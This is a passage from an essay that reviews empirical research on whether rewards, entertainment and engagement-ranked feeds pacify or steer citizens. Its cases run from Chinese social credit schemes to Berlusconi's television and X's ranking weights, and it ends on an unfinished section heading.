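MERICS called social credit the least digitised of China's high-tech monitoring projects, because officials still did most of the investigating, reporting and deciding. Only 10 to 25 per cent of the records in some databases of blacklisted companies and people reached the central system. A 2021 revision of the law on administrative penalties suggested that a person should check evidence gathered by machines.

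City schemes are often just as simple. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, studied public documents and apps from a selection of cities. In Changde, a resident gains 20 points for donating to charity and loses 30 for smoking where it is banned. These scores could be calculated in a spreadsheet. Hangzhou probably uses a more complex model, since it has set up a big data laboratory to refine its score, but it hasn't disclosed how the score works.

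Results from these schemes therefore can't show what AI adds to control by reward, only whether points and perks change behaviour at all. If people ignore a parking discount, software that delivers it faster won't help much.

### Meritown

The most detailed account of a Chinese point scheme covers a north-eastern city of a million people, which the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas call "Meritown" to hide its identity. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford University brief on their 2024 study, reports that every adult starts with 1,000 points, which puts them at level A, and can move between eight levels, from AAA down to D. Banks and the traffic police supply some of the data. The staff of village and neighbourhood committees report everyday behaviour, such as how people dispose of their rubbish.

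Meritown's 2019 rulebook has 389 rules. Of these, 124 add points and 265 take them away.

| What someone does | Points |
|---|---|
| Takes part in disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| Volunteers for 300 hours | +50 |
| Goes without a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Tutors privately while teaching at a public school | −20 |
| Heads a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Abuses a family member | −50 |

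The scheme scores very different acts on a single point scale, without asking about intent and circumstances as a court would. Someone who loses points for abusing a relative can earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering. At that rate, it takes 60 hours to earn back the points lost for one outing without a mask.

Residents at level AAA get perks such as cheaper heating, much like the €20 discount in the invented city, while the police monitor residents at level D. By the baseline test, the cheaper heating is an offer and the monitoring is a threat. The distinction is harder to draw for public servants, who have to earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion and, since 2020, have been able to earn them only by volunteering. Because they are also protecting a career they already had, the "bonus" works as a threat.

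Some offences immediately lower a person's level, however many points they have. A drunk driving conviction, for example, takes someone from AAA to B. Political acts make up a quarter of these 71 severe offences, the largest share of any type. Two thirds of the political offences involve petitioning, or taking a complaint to the government. Petitioning is legal, but local officials often discourage it.

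This fits De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci's theory that threats take fewer resources than rewards where nearly everyone already complies. Officials can punish the few residents who petition, but because many residents never volunteer or give to charity, officials reward those who do. Meritown suggests that a government can reward good works and still rely on threats against people who complain about the government.

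About two thirds of the acts that cost points, and 83 per cent of the severe ones, already violated laws or regulations. This makes it hard to tell what the points achieve, because a driver who stays sober may fear the police much more than a lower credit level. The rules that go beyond the law are easier to change than laws are. Officials added the mask penalty quickly during the pandemic, and created more rewards for volunteering when the city ran a campaign to promote it.

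The rules also treat groups differently. Rural residents face 28 per cent of the penalties but get only 6 per cent of the chances to earn rewards, while urban residents face 12 per cent of the penalties and get 48 per cent of the chances. These percentages presumably refer to rules aimed at particular groups, since 81 per cent of the reward rules apply to everyone. Government staff have more ways than ordinary citizens to reach the top levels, but they can also lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public.

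Liu and Rona-Tas drew on the rulebook, 45 other policy documents, more than 100 interviews, and three years of fieldwork. They can show what officials wanted people to do, but they didn't compare residents' behavior before and after the scheme began, or with behavior in a similar city without one.

### Cities that mostly hand out perks

Meritown's scheme is unusually broad and punitive. Chen and Grossklags found 56 local schemes that score individuals, all launched between 2017 and 2022. These schemes concentrate on rewards and often mention no penalty for a low score. SCCEI counted only 19 cities out of about 330, perhaps because Chen and Grossklags also included county-level cities. MERICS reported that pilot schemes that tried to push people to do more than the law requires had closed or become voluntary.

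The perks are modest. People with good scores can typically park more cheaply, borrow library books without a deposit, see a doctor before paying and visit tourist sites at a discount. Several of these rewards waive a requirement that the institution itself imposes. A library spends almost nothing when it drops its deposit for people with good scores, but it could drop the deposit for everyone. Baldwin's man in the rocking boat similarly offered to remove a nuisance he had created, although a library has an ordinary reason to require a deposit, since it wants its books back.

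Some of the incentives are also badly designed. Yiwu gives no points for charitable donations below 3,000 yuan (about $415), two points for donations between 3,000 and 10,000 yuan, and three for anything larger. A resident who planned to give 500 yuan gains no points by giving 600. Someone who planned to give 5,000 could keep 2,000 of it and get the same two points.

Hangzhou avoids this problem by keeping its formula secret. Chen and Grossklags suggest that some cities may do so on purpose, because people who don't know what lowers their score may behave more carefully in general. Secrecy could work for threats, but it seems a poor way to use rewards, which strengthen a particular behaviour only if people connect the two.

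City governments may have little reason to improve these schemes. China's central government rates cities on a scale from 0 to 100, and more than half the points depend on how they apply social credit to businesses and government bodies. The indicators give no particular weight to scoring individuals, and a city can lose many points for stretching "credit" to cover too much. But ten cities agreed in 2022 to work towards honouring one another's scores, which would make a good score more useful to people who travel.

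### Approval without much use

Hangzhou's scheme has more than five million registered users, but that figure doesn't show whether the scheme changed their behaviour. In 44 interviews about local government schemes, Chinese citizens mostly spoke well of the schemes but didn't use them. Joining was voluntary, and they lost nothing by staying out. Some had never heard of their own city's scheme. Others thought that keeping up a good score would take too much effort, worried about privacy or errors, or didn't find the benefits attractive.

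*Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, analyses 2,362,201 participation records from "Longshan", a scheme in northern China. The records cover 2019 to 2023, and the paper also draws on 135 interviews and ten months of observation. It sorts participants into five groups. Most residents took part only occasionally, usually through neighbourhood activities that earn few points. A small, well-connected group had access to city-level activities that earn more, and built up the highest scores.

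The most active participants were *dama*, older women with free time and close ties to the scheme's organisers. Middle-aged Party members with jobs came second, because they had connections but less time. Some retired or freelance street cleaners and maintenance workers had plenty of time and had volunteered repeatedly, yet their scores stayed near zero. The paper attributes this mainly to their weak ties to the organisers.

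A score like this partly measures who knows the organisers. The scheme may also reward people for what they would have done anyway. If a retired woman already helped at her neighbourhood committee every week, her points don't show that the scheme changed her behaviour. The records count participation, so they can't distinguish people who started volunteering because of the scheme from those who were already volunteering.

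Public approval is easier to measure but doesn't show much about behaviour either. In an online survey of about 2,200 people in 2018, the political scientist Genia Kostka found that 80 per cent approved of social credit systems and 1 per cent disapproved. Respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the government, and they may also have known only about the systems' benefits.

Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao tested the second possibility in an experiment with 750 students in three regions of China. Reading about how the government could use the system for repression significantly lowered students' support, while reading about its role in keeping social order didn't raise it. In a separate national survey, people who had learned about the system from state media were more favourable to it. So part of the approval depends on people not connecting the perks with the punishments, as Skinner would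 have expected. But these studies measured opinions, and people who disapprove of the system may still take part in it.

### Rewards in other countries

Other governments have run reward schemes with narrower goals, and researchers have measured the effects of a few. Singapore's Health Promotion Board gives residents points for walking and other healthy behaviour, and residents can exchange the points for shopping vouchers. People who sign up may have been planning to exercise more anyway, so researchers can't measure the vouchers' effect from participants' step counts alone.

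A randomised trial in Singapore avoided this problem. Eric Finkelstein and colleagues divided 800 employees into four groups: one without activity trackers, one with trackers only, one with trackers and up to 30 Singapore dollars a week in cash for reaching weekly step targets, and one with trackers that earned money for charity instead. After six months, the cash group was doing 29 more minutes of moderate or vigorous exercise a week than the group without trackers. The increase was real but small for the money, and Finkelstein and colleagues found no improvement in health.

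Since 2024, Rwanda has paid consumers a tenth of the value added tax on purchases they register, to encourage them to ask for receipts. Shops that issue no receipt can hide the sale from the tax authority. São Paulo has run a similar scheme since 2007, with tax rebates and lottery prizes. The economist Joana Naritomi estimated that it raised the sales shops reported by at least 21 per cent over four years. After paying for the rewards, the state still collected 9.3 per cent more tax.

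This effect is far larger than most nudges achieve. The scheme combines reward with threat, because shoppers get a rebate while shops face a greater chance of getting caught. The state uses small rewards to recruit millions of shoppers as inspectors. Meritown similarly gives residents points for reporting problems.

In Russia's 2021 parliamentary election, Moscow entered people who voted online into a draw for flats, cars and shopping points. The prizes didn't depend on which party people chose. But online voting is harder for observers to check than paper ballots, and when officials added the online votes, opposition candidates lost their leads in several districts and alleged fraud. Some public employees also said that their managers had pressed them to register, so it's impossible to tell from the turnout how many people the prizes persuaded.

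European cities have tried gentler versions. Chen and Grossklags mention that Bologna introduced a "Smart Citizen Wallet" in 2022 to reward "virtuous" behaviour. The European Union has since restricted social scoring. A scheme like Bologna's is more like a supermarket loyalty card than like Meritown, because residents who ignore it lose nothing.

### When the rewards stop

A reward can weaken the reasons people already had for doing something, which economists call crowding out. Finkelstein and colleagues' trial gives some support for this. Six months after the payments ended, people who had received cash were no longer clearly more active than people without trackers. People who had worn the same tracker without being paid were exercising 37 minutes a week more than those without trackers, and about 23 minutes a week more than those who had been paid.

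Chance may have widened this gap, because the tracker alone had shown no clear effect while the payments were running and, oddly, worked better later. The charity group kept most of its gains, which suggests that cash payments may do more harm than rewards that fit people's motives.

Crowding out seems less of a danger for acts that people do once or rarely. In Sweden, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered a random group of people 200 kronor, about $24, to get vaccinated against Covid. The offer raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points, from about 72 per cent, and follow-up research didn't find that it had put people off later doses. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim offered American blood donors gift cards worth $5 to $15. More people gave blood, and cards of higher value had a larger effect. But some of the extra donations would otherwise have been made elsewhere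 or later, and the offer neither raised nor lowered donations in the long term.

Habits are harder to create. Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes, many of which offered small rewards, on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Nearly half raised attendance by 9 to 27 per cent while they ran, but only 8 per cent of the programmes had a measurable effect after they ended. The best programme gave people points worth a few extra cents for returning after they missed a planned workout, a well-timed reward of the kind software can deliver cheaply.

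Punishments can crowd out good motives too. When Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could buy. They kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine. Crowding out is therefore a reason to be careful about using either rewards or punishments to encourage civic behaviour, and it doesn't clearly favour punishments.

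The trials suggest that the effects of payments on everyday habits often vanish when the payments stop, so a ruler would have to keep paying indefinitely. This may not be a disadvantage if he wants citizens to depend on him.

### A trial of a citizen score

A city could test whether its score changes behaviour by randomly choosing which neighbourhoods get it first. One group would get no scheme, a second would get points and perks, a third would get the same perks along with penalties, and a fourth would get perks of equal value without any points. The fourth group is needed because points themselves might change behaviour, through pride or embarrassment, even among people who don't want the perks. To test what AI adds, the city could let software choose and time the perks for half of the residents in the second group.

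The researchers would have to measure both behaviour that earns points and behaviour that doesn't, without using the score. For example, they could weigh unsorted rubbish and check whether residents who gain points for volunteering stop helping their neighbours in ways that earn none. After two years, the city would withdraw the perks from half the neighbourhoods and keep measuring for another year.

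Such a trial would need many people, because the effects are likely to be small. If 70 per cent of residents already sort their rubbish, then by the usual statistical standards researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group to detect a rise to 72 per cent. They would need more if they assigned whole neighbourhoods to each group instead of individuals, since neighbours tend to behave alike. A city of a million people could easily run a trial of this size.

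Counting the petitions from each neighbourhood would be equally simple. If petitions fell only where residents faced penalties, the perks would be producing tidier streets and more volunteers without making residents politically quieter. If petitions fell just as much where residents got only perks, that would be the first good evidence from a citizen score for Huxley's prediction.

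## Whether entertainment keeps people out of politics

If Postman was right that a government needn't ban books nobody wants to read, a ruler could end censorship, including of the internet, and let people fill their evenings with games and films. Writers who make this claim often fail to distinguish three effects of entertainment. People might lose interest in politics and stop looking for news. They might become content enough to tolerate a government they would otherwise resent. Or they might change their opinions, because the entertainment carries a message or makes them easier to persuade. Each effect can occur without the others, so someone who never reads the news can still be furious about their rent.

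### Free news that few students read

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) gave students in Beijing a way around China's internet censorship and tracked how they used it for 18 months. In November 2015 they recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two universities and set aside 331 who already used software to get around the censorship. They gave a randomly chosen two thirds of the rest a free subscription to a tool that opens blocked sites, including Google, YouTube and The New York Times. The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

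They also encouraged a random two thirds of the students, some with the tool and some without, to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters about blocked news sites. For the next two months they ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that students could find on the front page of the Times's Chinese edition. They then stopped the encouragement but kept tracking students for another year.

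Free access to a tool for bypassing censorship changed very little on its own. Only 55 per cent of the students who got the tool from Chen and Yang without encouragement activated it, while 86 per cent of 100 students given a free account with a Chinese video-streaming service activated it within a week. Students who regularly used the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news. They might have come across political material on social media, where Chen and Yang couldn't see what they read, but they spent no more time on foreign sites in weeks with a lot of sensitive news.

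The newsletters made little difference either, but once the quizzes began, students who had switched on the tool read the Times for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. They read much more when Chinese outlets left out a breaking story, such as the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak about offshore wealth. At the end, about 23 per cent of the encouraged students who had been given the tool paid to keep it.

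Reading also changed what the students believed and planned. Those who had both the tool and the encouragement trusted the central government less than the other students did, by 1.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9 per cent in 2017, while the others expected 6.8 per cent. About 35 per cent planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, compared with 21 per cent of the others. They were no more likely to report joining protests. Their beliefs did not always become more accurate, since they grew too pessimistic about Chinese shares and too optimistic about American growth.

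This supports Huxley's starting point. Most of these students didn't want the news their government was hiding, even when they could get it for free. Fear doesn't seem to explain this. About 69 per cent openly told the researchers that they didn't completely trust the central government, almost the same share as when a survey technique concealed individual answers. Many also used the tool to watch pornography, although they had agreed to let it log their browsing.

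But Huxley's Controllers produce people who never want what they can't have, whereas quizzes worth at most $10 were enough to overcome these students' indifference. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated foreign news until they tried it, though they can't rule out that the students just formed a habit. The experiment also varied access to news, not entertainment, so it can't show whether films and games or years of censorship and propaganda had made the students incurious.

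Chen and Yang's study suggests why a government with an uninterested public would keep its censors. In a simulation where every student got a tool to bypass the firewall, the share who knew about the Panama Papers rose by only 3 percentage points. Adding encouragement to read foreign news raised it by another 30 points, to 98 per cent, partly because students told their roommates. Without the firewall, foreign newspapers could advertise in China and encourage readers themselves.

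### Friction and flooding

Censors can exploit people's weak interest in political information without hiding it completely. In her book *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts calls one method friction, or making information slow, expensive or awkward to reach. For example, China's government cuts off some of the cheaper tools for getting around the firewall during the annual meeting of its parliament. It leaves many of them working for the rest of the year, presumably because businesses rely on them. Another method is flooding, or burying information under other material.

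Making information harder to reach works well on people who have only a mild interest in it, but it can backfire when it disrupts their entertainment. In September 2014 the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Chen and Yang describe research by William Hobbs and Roberts, who found that many users then obtained circumvention tools and went on to visit other blocked sites for the first time, which exposed them to political information.

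The best evidence on flooding comes from emails leaked from a local propaganda office. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, used them to identify comments officials had posted while posing as ordinary citizens. They estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million such comments a year. The comments mostly praised China and the Communist Party's revolutionary history and avoided controversial subjects, rather than arguing with critics as many observers had assumed. Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract* reports that most of the writers were government employees who posted in their off hours, with no sign of extra pay.

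The national total is an extrapolation from one place, so it is much less certain than the description of the posts' content. The emails also can't show whether the posts distracted anyone. They are evidence that officials believe changing the subject works, which matters because a language model can now write such cheerful filler for very little money. However, patriotic slogans are hardly entertainment, and readers may scroll past them.

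### Western television in East Germany

East Germany's rulers at first treated foreign television as a threat. In the 1960s, youth squads from the ruling party tore down hundreds of rooftop aerials pointed towards the West. By the 1980s the government had given up, and between 85 and 90 per cent of East Germans regularly watched West German channels. Distance and hills kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district, in the south-east.

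*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this accident of geography to estimate how West German television affected viewers. It compared Dresden with seven other districts, because people who already disliked the regime may have been keener to watch, which would distort a simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers. The data came from a once-secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly in their teens and twenties, from the winter of 1988–89. In Dresden 64 per cent never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in the other districts.

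Watching West German television made East Germans more supportive of the regime, by roughly 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. For instance, they agreed more strongly that they felt closely attached to East Germany. It also raised their satisfaction with their leisure options by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, which would fit another explanation, that scenes of crime and unemployment put them off capitalism, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that television mainly offered an escape from queues and indoctrination, and so made life under the regime easier to bear.

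Emigration applications fit this account. East Germans who applied to leave risked losing their jobs. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district with no signal averaged 6 applications per 1,000 residents a year, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least a partial signal. When residents of the town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, local party officials begged their superiors to let it stay, reporting that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. In August 1988 the party leadership lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

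Part of the difference may come from resentment in Dresden rather than contentment elsewhere. Nearly all other East Germans could watch these channels. People in Dresden were missing something their compatriots took for granted, and they complained to the authorities. If expectations matter as much as Baldwin thought, a ruler would gain less by introducing television where nobody had it than he would lose by taking it away.

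Contentment also didn't keep the regime in power. The Berlin Wall fell nine months after the survey ended. Kern later studied whether West German television had helped the 1989 protests spread, and The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reports that he concluded it hadn't. The programmes seem to have made young East Germans a little fonder of their government, but not to have determined whether it survived.

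### Italian viewers who went on voting

West German channels carried news as well as entertainment, which makes it hard to separate their effects. They are easier to separate in Italy. In the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a television network, Mediaset, by taking over local stations. Light entertainment filled 63 per cent of its airtime and films another 27 per cent, and the network had no news bulletins until 1991. The state broadcaster gave a third of its time to news.

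Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared towns that could watch Mediaset by 1985 with towns that got it a few years later. To avoid comparing rich cities with poor villages, they used differences in signal strength caused by hills and valleys between towns in the same small area. Before Mediaset arrived, towns with stronger and weaker signals had voted similarly.

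Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994. For each standard deviation of extra signal a town had in 1985, his party, Forza Italia, won 0.85 percentage points more of the vote. The advantage lasted until the 2008 election. It had gone by 2013, but the same towns gave about half a percentage point more to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with a very different ideology. Early viewers were also more likely to agree that politicians only want people's votes, which doesn't suggest they were content.

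Turnout matters most for the claim that entertainment distracts people from politics. Towns with early access to Mediaset did not have lower turnout than others in any of the six elections from 1994 to 2013, and in 2013 their turnout was slightly higher. Entertainment did change whom people voted for.

Some viewers did lose interest in politics. For each standard deviation of extra signal, people who were under ten in 1985 became 15 percentage points less likely to say as adults that politics interested them, and about 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. They also did worse on numeracy tests. People who were 55 or older in 1985 showed no clear loss of interest. They grew attached to the network and were 17 points more likely to get their news from it once it introduced bulletins, which favoured Berlusconi. Both groups became more likely to vote for him, the younger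 probably because they cared and knew less, and the older because of the news.

These age-group estimates are less reliable than the results for whole towns, because they rest on surveys of a few thousand people and are surprisingly large for the effect of a few extra years of game shows. If they are roughly right, a ruler should be wary of relying on entertainment, since voters who know little about politics may be as easy for the next populist to win over as they are for him.

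### Short videos

Young adults now get much of their entertainment from short videos, which often mix politics with jokes and recipes. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and asked some of them to follow five new creators between August and December 2024. Depending on their group, they followed progressive political commentators, lifestyle creators who occasionally posted a progressive policy video, or creators who almost never covered politics. To keep people watching, the researchers paid some participants $20 for passing a quiz every two weeks.

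Even people who were paid to follow non-political creators ended up knowing more about politics than people who followed nobody new, the opposite of what the distraction theory predicts. This is probably because the quizzes led people to spend about 10 per cent more time on social media during an election campaign, and they came across political content there anyway. A ruler who controls the whole feed could prevent that exposure.

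None of the groups became more or less likely to register, vote or protest. Turnout in 2024 was unusually high, so it may have been hard to raise further, but it had plenty of room to fall. The opinions of people who followed either kind of progressive creator shifted left by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with those of people who followed non-political creators. The mostly non-political progressive creators had this effect with far fewer political videos. Their followers found them more trustworthy, and their recipes and jokes apparently made people more willing to listen.

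Influencers were also more persuasive than state media in a study of foreign propaganda. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of TikTok and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Videos by influencers who present China favourably improved viewers' opinion of the country, while videos from Chinese state media worsened it. When people were free to skip videos, they watched both kinds at about the same rate, so the influencers' advantage didn't come from holding attention for longer. The researchers measured opinions straight after viewing, and the effects may have disappeared a month later.

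### An experiment with AI-made entertainment

People made nearly all the entertainment in these studies. Software that invents a serial for each viewer might hold viewers' attention more than Mediaset did, or bore them sooner because they can't discuss it with friends. Researchers could test this by building an app like Incerti and colleagues' and randomly assigning people to four groups for six months. One group would get non-political entertainment made by AI, the second non-political entertainment made by people, the third AI-made entertainment with occasional praise for a government policy, and the fourth no app.

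| Effect | What the researchers would measure | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Less interest | How often people open a free newspaper subscription, and what they know about current events | Both fall, even among people who are as dissatisfied as before |
| More contentment | Satisfaction with life and with the government | Both rise, while people follow the news as much as before |
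| Changed opinions | Views on the policy and trust in politicians, before and after | Support for the policy rises mainly among people who saw the praise |

The researchers would need to measure changes in trust separately, because entertainment might make people more cynical about politicians even without a political message, as it may have done in Italy. They should also observe how people respond to a real local grievance, such as a rise in bus fares, because even attentive citizens have little reason to act when nothing is wrong.

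Halfway through the experiment, the researchers could pay a random half of each group to read the news for two months, as Chen and Yang did. If people with the AI-made serials stopped reading as soon as the payments ended, while the others continued, then this kind of entertainment would suppress interest in the news more lastingly than any entertainment the Beijing students had. At the end, the researchers could switch the app off for some users and keep it running for the rest. If those who lost it became angrier than people who had never had it, a ruler who used such an app to keep the public quiet would have to keep it running.

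## Whether engagement-driven feeds work against their users' own judgement

A social media company mostly predicts what its users will do, because it can't ask them what they want to see every time they open its app. In August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published much of the code behind its main feed, "For You", including the numbers used to rank posts, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

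JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains the code X uses to rank posts. The software gathers a few thousand posts and makes about sixty predictions for each, such as how likely the user is to like it, reply to it or report it, and how many seconds she will look at it. It multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that Twitter's 2023 formula also scored posts by adding up weighted predictions.

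Suppose Maria opens the app and sees two posts. One is from a gardening account she follows and would teach her something she wants to know. The other is a stranger's insult to the party she votes for, and she will regret spending 15 minutes arguing about it. The weights below are X's, but the predictions are invented.

| | Gardening post | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| **Like** (weight 0.5) | 20% → 0.10 | 2% → 0.01 |
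| **Reply** (weight 5) | 1% → 0.05 | 8% → 0.40 |
| **Viewing time** (0.004 a second) | 30 seconds → 0.12 | 20 seconds → 0.08 |
| **Report** (weight −234) | 0% → 0 | 0.05% → −0.12 |
| **Total** | 0.27 | 0.37 |

X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, which lowers the insult's score to 0.28. The insult still ranks first, although Maria is ten times as likely to like the gardening post. If she and the gardener followed each other, X could raise the weight on a reply from 5 to 20. The gardening post would then score 0.42 and rank first.

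X introduced that higher weight for friends in July 2026. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait", or posts that provoke anger, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). The study Engadget covered, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. It compared posts from the accounts each person followed with posts in their For You feed. The For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a person's values than posts that matched them.

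People seldom reply to posts, and often do so to object. According to an article in Fast Company Middle East, X's system learns most from these replies and so sends people more of what they objected to. The effect was stronger for Democrats, who objected more to the posts they replied to. Bier said that X's changes have since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, so the study may describe an outdated version of the feed.

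### The impulsive self and the reflective self

A company could make this mistake even if it only wanted its users to be happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from how much the guest ate.

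In their model, a person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and knows when it has had enough. But whenever a post appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
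- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self.

The average session lasts 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*) posts. The first term is the average number of posts the person wanted to see, and the second is the average number she scrolled through after she wanted to stop. Her average net benefit is (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*). If this is negative, she doesn't open the app.

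Suppose each post is worth 2 to Maria while she is interested, her time is worth 1, and *q* is 0.9, so she wants ten posts on average.

| The feed | Posts she wants | Posts she can't resist | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hooks her (*p* = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds her interest longer (*q* = 0.95, *p* = 0) | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More tempting (*p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
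| Much more tempting (*p* = 10/11) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

A company that measured only session length would see the same doubling whether it had made the feed twice as good for Maria or worthless to her. If the company made the feed any more tempting than in the last row, she would quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

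More engagement isn't always bad in this model. If the posts that tempt Maria most are also more enjoyable, her benefit can rise with her session length up to a point, then fall. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. A defender of revealed preference could ask why the Maria who makes resolutions should overrule the Maria who enjoys an argument, since resolutions can be unrealistic too. Mathematics can't settle that question, but experiments can show how often people want to restrain themselves.

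### Likes, habits and limits

Feeds also reward people for posting. Animals press a lever more often when it brings food at a higher rate. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether people likewise post sooner when they have been getting more likes. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, a model in which people learn from likes explained the timing of posts better than one in which they don't.

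A correlation between likes and posting doesn't show that likes cause posting, since a holiday might give someone both better photographs and more time to post them. Lindström and colleagues therefore varied the rate of likes in an experiment with 176 people on an imitation social network, and found that it affected how soon people posted again. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* reports a similar test, in which adolescents' mood fell more than adults' when they got fewer likes.

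But people can respond to rewards without regretting it. A musician who practises more because audiences clap isn't acting against her own judgement. Better evidence of regret comes from giving people a way to restrain themselves and seeing whether they use it.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. The researchers paid some of them to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for about three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that using them is partly a habit. Other participants got a tool for limiting their own future screen time, which reduced their use by an average of 22 minutes a day even though they weren't paid to use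 it. People who were already spending as much time as they wanted would have had little reason to set such limits.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The figure depends on their economic model. It also doesn't measure how much of the problem comes from ranking, because the apps also have notifications, messages and friends, and a web browser has no single feed.

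In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, which freed about an hour a day. People who left became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, and used Facebook less after the experiment ended, but they knew less about the news. Before the experiment, the median user asked for about $100 to give up Facebook for those four weeks. That is a lot for something that seemed to make people slightly less happy, though they may have valued it for news and contact with friends rather than for happiness.

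People may also use a platform mainly because everyone around them does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students to put prices on TikTok and Instagram, and gave them a financial reason to answer honestly. In the 2023 version of the paper, students on average wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10.

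A standard economic study would count the $59 as a benefit of TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that much of it reflects the harm of being left out, which TikTok itself creates. Their result concerns the whole product, so it would hold even if TikTok showed videos in the order people posted them. It also comes from students, who may fear being left out more than older people do.

### What users say about the posts they get

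The most direct way to test ranking is to ask people about individual posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

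The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents. Readers wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the newest political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, even though Twitter's tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

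But when Milli and colleagues counted all tweets, not just political ones, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also made them feel a little happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. So engagement conflicted with what people said they wanted mainly on political tweets, and someone who follows football and baking might lose very little.

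Giving people the feed they ask for could cause other problems. Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets in each person's feed by whether that person wanted more like them. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they left out tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The study had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might be able to find polite ones from the other side.

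*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, in which people used controls to set how much weight their feeds gave to various values. The resulting feeds were very different from the ones ranked by engagement. But the participants were choosing on reflection, during a study, and might have found their new feeds dull after a month.

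### Whether changing a feed changes political views

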